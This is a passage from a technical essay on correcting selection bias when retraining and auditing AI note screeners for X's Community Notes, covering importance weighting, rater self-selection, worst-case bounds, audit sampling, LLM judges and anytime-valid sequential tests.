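Some screeners have usable propensities without deliberate exploration. The Community Writer, for example, runs the Helpfulness Rejector repeatedly, and the runs may give different verdicts on a borderline draft. Miller and colleagues report that it also samples the Recent Context Rejector five times. X could rerun the rejectors many times on the notes it submitted, estimate how often each note would have passed, and weight its ratings by the inverse of that rate. This would not correct for drafts that fail every time, because they have no ratings.

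Weighting also does little for a model flexible enough to fit each kind of note separately. All context notes in the example have the same weight, so their approval rate is 40% with or without weighting. But if a model must make the same prediction for all notes, weighting moves that prediction from 30.5% to 35%. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the general rule that weighting is unnecessary if the model can represent the true pattern and useful if the model is too rigid to do so, which can happen even with very large models.

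Weighting can harm a flexible model. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) tested this on students' math scores with a model made up of many decision trees. Without weights, the model's 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time. This fell to 38% with raw weights based on all the students' characteristics, and the best weighted version reached 89%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) also warns that standard weighting can be unstable in small samples. It discusses partial corrections that raise the weights to a power, from zero, which ignores the weights, to one, which applies them fully.

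A large language model is probably closer to the flexible case, so developers should first make sure that people rate some notes of every kind. Weights still help measure the screener's accuracy over a whole batch, and they can also help when old, mistaken data outnumber the new. In the exploration example where the old estimate for context notes counted as 5,000 ratings, correcting it took 67 rounds at 25 trials per round. If each trial counts as 20 ratings, the correction takes four rounds, but chance errors in each round's 25 ratings also have 20 times the influence.

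Weights correct for which notes people rated, but not for how screening has changed the raters. In the earlier example, where familiarity doubled approval of stock openings to 40%, a perfectly weighted sample would give 40%, which is accurate for today's raters. To learn what people would have thought without the screener, X would need a randomly chosen group of raters who had seen unscreened notes for some time.

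### Who rates which notes

Even if the developers choose notes at random, volunteers choose which to rate. Schnabel and colleagues studied this kind of selection in film ratings, where people mostly watch and rate what they expect to like. Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random" because whether a rating exists depends on what it would have been.

This selection can make a bad predictor look better than a good one. Schnabel and colleagues started with 100,000 real film ratings and filled in the missing ones, so that every user had a rating for every film. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, with high ratings much more likely to appear. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another made the same mistake with four-star films. The first set was about four times as inaccurate, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the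 revealed ratings, the first set's error appeared to be only 0.011, against 0.173 for the second, because so few one-star ratings were revealed. Weighting recovered both true errors to three decimal places.

In that test the researchers knew the propensities. When people choose for themselves, developers have to estimate them, and one way requires a small random sample. The propensity of a rating with value r is

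(share of r among volunteered ratings × overall chance of a rating) / share of r in the random sample.

Suppose side B's volunteers rate 10% of the notes they see, and 80% of their ratings are "not helpful". When X asks a random sample of side B's raters about randomly chosen notes, only 50% of their ratings are "not helpful". The propensity is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 16% for a "not helpful" rating and 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 4% for a "helpful" one. Each "helpful" rating should therefore count four times as much as a "not helpful" one, which raises side B's approval from 20% to 50%.

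Schnabel and colleagues used this method on Yahoo's song ratings. They trained on over 300,000 ratings that users had volunteered and tested on ratings of randomly assigned songs, after setting aside a small part of the random ratings to estimate the propensities. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second test, 290 people shopped for a coat in a simulated online store, then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The researchers estimated the propensities from customers' and coats' characteristics, and weighting cut the error only from 1.20 to 1.09. Estimated propensities can be imperfect and still help, as long as they are better than assuming that every rating is equally likely to be observed.

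Later methods also use a few random ratings to correct a larger biased set. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes several that use the random ratings to adjust both the propensities and the predictions for missing ratings. It also explains that these samples are small because random ratings are expensive.

The bridging score partly solves this problem by adjusting for each rater's leniency and viewpoint. But it can't correct for cases where the people on side B who rated a note aren't typical of side B. If mainly the annoyed ones rate it, the note's score will be too low, and a screener trained on the score will learn to reject similar notes.

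Li and Bakker's results give some idea of how much the choice of raters matters. Across all ratings, their AI writer's notes and human notes on the same posts had nearly the same average bridging score, 0.25 and 0.24. They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same raters judged the AI and human notes. The AI notes then scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Both scores fell because each note had fewer ratings.

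Rater selection may not explain all of this change. The AI notes arrived late, which also lowered their scores in the full data, and the restricted comparison covers only 663 posts. People who rate every note could be unusual, although Li and Bakker found that they resembled other raters in leniency and politics. Despite the higher scores, there was no clear difference in how many notes would become Helpful. A stronger test would assign raters to notes at random.

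### Bounds for notes that nobody rates

If the screener uses a hard threshold and never explores, developers can still calculate the lowest and highest possible approval rates for the whole batch. In the two-kinds example, people approve 150 corrections and rate no context notes. The rate must then be between 15%, if they would reject every context note, and 65%, if they would approve them all. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) call these identification bounds in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*.

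Twenty-five trial ratings barely narrow the bounds. With 10 approvals, the possible range is still 16% to 63.5%, because 475 context notes remain unrated. The much more precise estimate of 35%, give or take 10 points, is valid only if the developers picked the 25 at random.

Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the bounds with an assumption instead. They suppose that similar items have similar outcomes, and that the chance of approval changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two items. Every accepted item then limits what a rejected one can be:

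- The lower limit is the highest value of (approval of an accepted item − L × its distance), or zero if that is negative.
- The upper limit is the lowest value of (approval of an accepted item + L × its distance), or 100% if that is higher.

If people approve 30% of corrections, and L times the distance from corrections to context notes is 10 percentage points, the approval rate for context notes must be between 20% and 40%.

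The next step is to train the model for the worst case within these limits. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss on a note if people approve it, ℓ₀ its loss if they don't, and Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. If the true chance of approval is a, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + aΔ. This is a straight line in a, so its highest value is always at one of the two limits. Valdrighi and colleagues replace this maximum with a smooth formula that is never below it:

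ℓ₀ + log(e^(low × Δ) + e^(high × Δ)).

They use this loss for rejected items and the ordinary loss for accepted ones.

For a model that can fit context notes separately, limits of 20% and 40% lead to a prediction of about 31%, which is above the 25% threshold. The notes therefore pass in the next round, and their ratings correct the prediction to 40%. With no information, the limits are 0% and 100% and the prediction is 50%. Worst-case training can therefore cause exploration as a side effect when the threshold is low.

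At a threshold of 50%, worst-case retraining may only limit the damage. In the one-parameter example behind Proposition 3.1, ordinary retraining lowered the prediction for context notes from just under 50% to 0.7%. Worst-case retraining with limits of zero and 100% would lower it only to about 47%, and the average loss on the batch would be 0.74 instead of about 4.5. But the context notes would still fall below the threshold, so people would never rate them.

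### The guarantee and the simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues compare their method with ideal retraining, which uses everyone's outcomes. For a logistic model whose feature vectors have length at most R, one worst-case retraining ends up at a distance from the ideal one of at most

κ = (R/γ) × share of items rejected × average width of their limits,

where γ is again the minimum curvature of the loss. If the model rejects 80% of items, the limits are 10 points wide on average and R/γ is 2, then κ is 0.16. Over many rounds, the distance to the stable point is eventually at most κ/(1 − η), where η is the factor by which ideal retraining shrinks distances each round. With η = 0.5 that comes to 0.32, provided that κ is at most 0.16 for every model the developers might deploy.

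This doesn't prove that retraining settles down. The model could keep moving within that distance, because the limits can jump from one item to the next, which would break a condition of the convergence theorem. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. But if people's tastes stay the same, the limits can only get tighter as the screener accepts new kinds of item.

In the lending simulation, the bounds for rejected applicants quickly narrowed to a width of about 0.1, and by the end the lower and upper bounds averaged 16% and 24%. The doubly robust method diverged, making it the only statistical correction to fail completely in that simulation.

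The likely reason is that it had no valid propensities. Under a hard threshold the true propensities are 1 and 0, so Valdrighi and colleagues had to use the model's predicted chance of repayment instead. For a rejected applicant, the doubly robust formula then returns the prediction unchanged, because there is no outcome to correct it. For an accepted applicant, it overcorrects. If the prediction is 60%, the assumed propensity is 50% and the applicant repays, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.4/0.5 = 1.4, an impossible repayment probability of 140%. Retraining on such values can carry the errors into the next round.

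The weak point of the worst-case method is that L can't be determined from accepted items alone, since approval could change slowly among accepted notes and sharply just below the threshold. The true L in the simulation was 0.15, and moderate errors did little harm. Overstating L by half raised the final distance from 0.212 to 0.282, and understating it by half lowered the distance to 0.159. When L is understated, however, the true rates may lie outside the limits, and the guarantee no longer applies.

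Valdrighi and colleagues also estimated a conservative upper bound for L from randomly accepted applicants. The bound was 0.457 with 200 applicants, 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000. The method is meant to avoid exploration, but it still needs either expert knowledge or many randomly accepted applicants.

Choosing L for notes would be even harder. The simulated applicants had only a credit score and a group membership, and an expert can judge how quickly repayment changes with a credit score. Two notes can differ by a single wrong date and get very different ratings. An L large enough to allow for that would put most limits close to 0% and 100%, unless the developers found a measure of distance that reflects what raters care about.

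### Auditing rejected drafts

An audit sample measures the screener's errors without any such assumption. The developers draw rejected drafts at random, with known probabilities, and have people rate them. The false-rejection rate is the share of rejected drafts that would have become Helpful.

In June 2026, about 9% of the notes that the Community Writer submitted became Helpful. If 9% of the drafts from the roughly 200,000 cases where it submitted nothing would also have become Helpful, the rejectors did no better than choosing at random. If only 1% of those drafts would have, a submitted note was nine times as likely to succeed as a rejected one. The success rate of submitted notes is the same in both cases, so it can't replace an audit of the rejected drafts.

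Suppose X audits one draft from each of 400 randomly chosen cases, and 12 become Helpful. The false-rejection rate is 3%, with a 95% margin of about 1.7 points. Across 200,000 cases, that is about 6,000 missed notes, with a range of roughly 2,700 to 9,300. The screening would probably have blocked more good notes than the 3,600 it let through. Fewer posts would be affected, since some cases were second attempts or revisions.

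For a rate of about p, the number of drafts needed for a margin of d is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

With p = 3%, a margin of error of 2 percentage points takes 280 drafts, or 2,800 ratings at ten per draft. A margin of 1 point takes about 1,120 drafts, or 11,200 ratings. Even if none of 300 audited drafts became Helpful, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 2,000 missed notes.

Developers may want to look harder at drafts that only just failed. They can do so by dividing the rejected drafts into groups by score, sampling at random within each group, and weighting each group by its real size. Suppose 20,000 rejected drafts scored close to the threshold and 180,000 far below it, and X audits 200 from each group. If 20 of the first group and 4 of the second become Helpful, the false-rejection rate is

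0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

The raw average would be 24 out of 400, or 6%. Auditing only the borderline drafts would be worse, because in this example the screener confidently rejected 3,600 of the 5,600 missed notes.

Choi and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on a language model's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's confidence. The confidence ratings were poorly calibrated, but that didn't bias the estimates, because the groups only determined where to sample. How the checks were divided among the groups mattered more. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when the number was proportional to the group's size. The best possible division would have reduced the error to 2.4 points.

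An audit of notes also needs enough people to rate each draft. A note with six ratings usually has no verdict, and counting it as a failure would make the screener look better than it is. X would therefore have to assign raters to the audited drafts instead of waiting for volunteers to find them, which would also reduce the bias from people choosing what to rate.

### Can a language model do the audit?

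Since ratings are scarce, developers might ask a second language model to judge the rejected drafts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for the judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of good items that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad items that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share q of all items, the true share of good ones is

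(q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity accepts 33% of the rejected drafts, the formula gives 0.03/0.6 = 5% as the share of rejected drafts that are good. About 86% of the drafts the judge accepts are bad.

When good drafts are this rare, the correction is very sensitive to the judge's specificity. The corrected estimate of the share of good drafts would be 8% if the specificity were 72%, and under 2% if it were 68%. People have to rate a sample of drafts to measure the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human labels give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points for a judge like this one, but that is still too wide to tell a rate of 1% from one of 9%.

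Choi and colleagues derive how many human labels a judge saves compared with having people check a random sample. By their formula, the judge in this example would need about 12 times as many labels as a direct audit for the same precision. In their experiments, models judged one another's exam answers, and only 6 of 56 pairings saved any labels on text questions, while none did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as not using it. These comparisons favor the judge because they leave out the work of finding enough good and bad examples to test it on. With a false-rejection rate of 3%, people would have to rate over 3,000 drafts to find 100 good ones.

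A judge can also help choose which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores track human ones. It draws 20 random subsets of texts, and people label the subset on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement on the full set. This took 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy. But the method deliberately gives up an unbiased estimate for a smaller typical error, which is risky when auditing a screener because the other models may undervalue the same notes as the screener does.

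### Checking the results as they come in

X would save ratings if it could stop an audit as soon as the answer was clear, but ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when used this way. A 95% interval computed once, at a planned point, has a 5% chance of missing the true rate. If developers compute it at ten evenly spaced points as the data grow, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%.

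Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, solve this problem with a method based on betting. A simple version can test whether the false-rejection rate is 9%, the level at which the rejectors would be useless. The test starts with a stake of 1. Each audited draft that fails multiplies the stake by 1.063, and each one that becomes Helpful multiplies it by 0.363. If the true rate is 9%, the average multiplier is

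0.91 × 1.063 + 0.09 × 0.363 = 1,

so the bet makes no money on average. A fair bet that can't go below zero has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting stake. The developers can therefore check after every draft and reject the 9% figure as soon as the stake reaches 20. If 3 of the first 102 drafts become Helpful, the stake is 20.3 and the audit can stop.

Gao and colleagues run such bets against every possible rate at once and keep the rates that the bets haven't ruled out. With at least 95% probability, the resulting interval contains the true rate at every check, however many the developers make.

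Their full method also uses language models to reduce the number of human labels needed. For each new item, it estimates how much human labels vary among similar items, and sends the item to people with a probability that rises with that variation but never falls below a set minimum. It then combines the labels with the models' predictions, much as a doubly robust estimate does. In simulations, an interval 10 points wide took 620 human labels on average, compared with 734 to 1,121 for four other methods. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, it took about 870, compared with 1,100 for the next best method.

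Sending people the items on which the language models disagreed most worked much worse than choosing items at random, and choosing by the models' own uncertainty worked about as well as random choice. The interval remained valid when the researchers made all the models biased or made them fail on the same items, because its validity depends on the random selection and not on the models.

The guarantee assumes that the items come from a fixed source and that people's standards stay the same. A screener in a retraining loop can violate both assumptions, because each new version rejects a different set of drafts and may change how people rate. X would therefore have to start a new audit after each retraining, and could use the previous audit's results only to decide where to sample.
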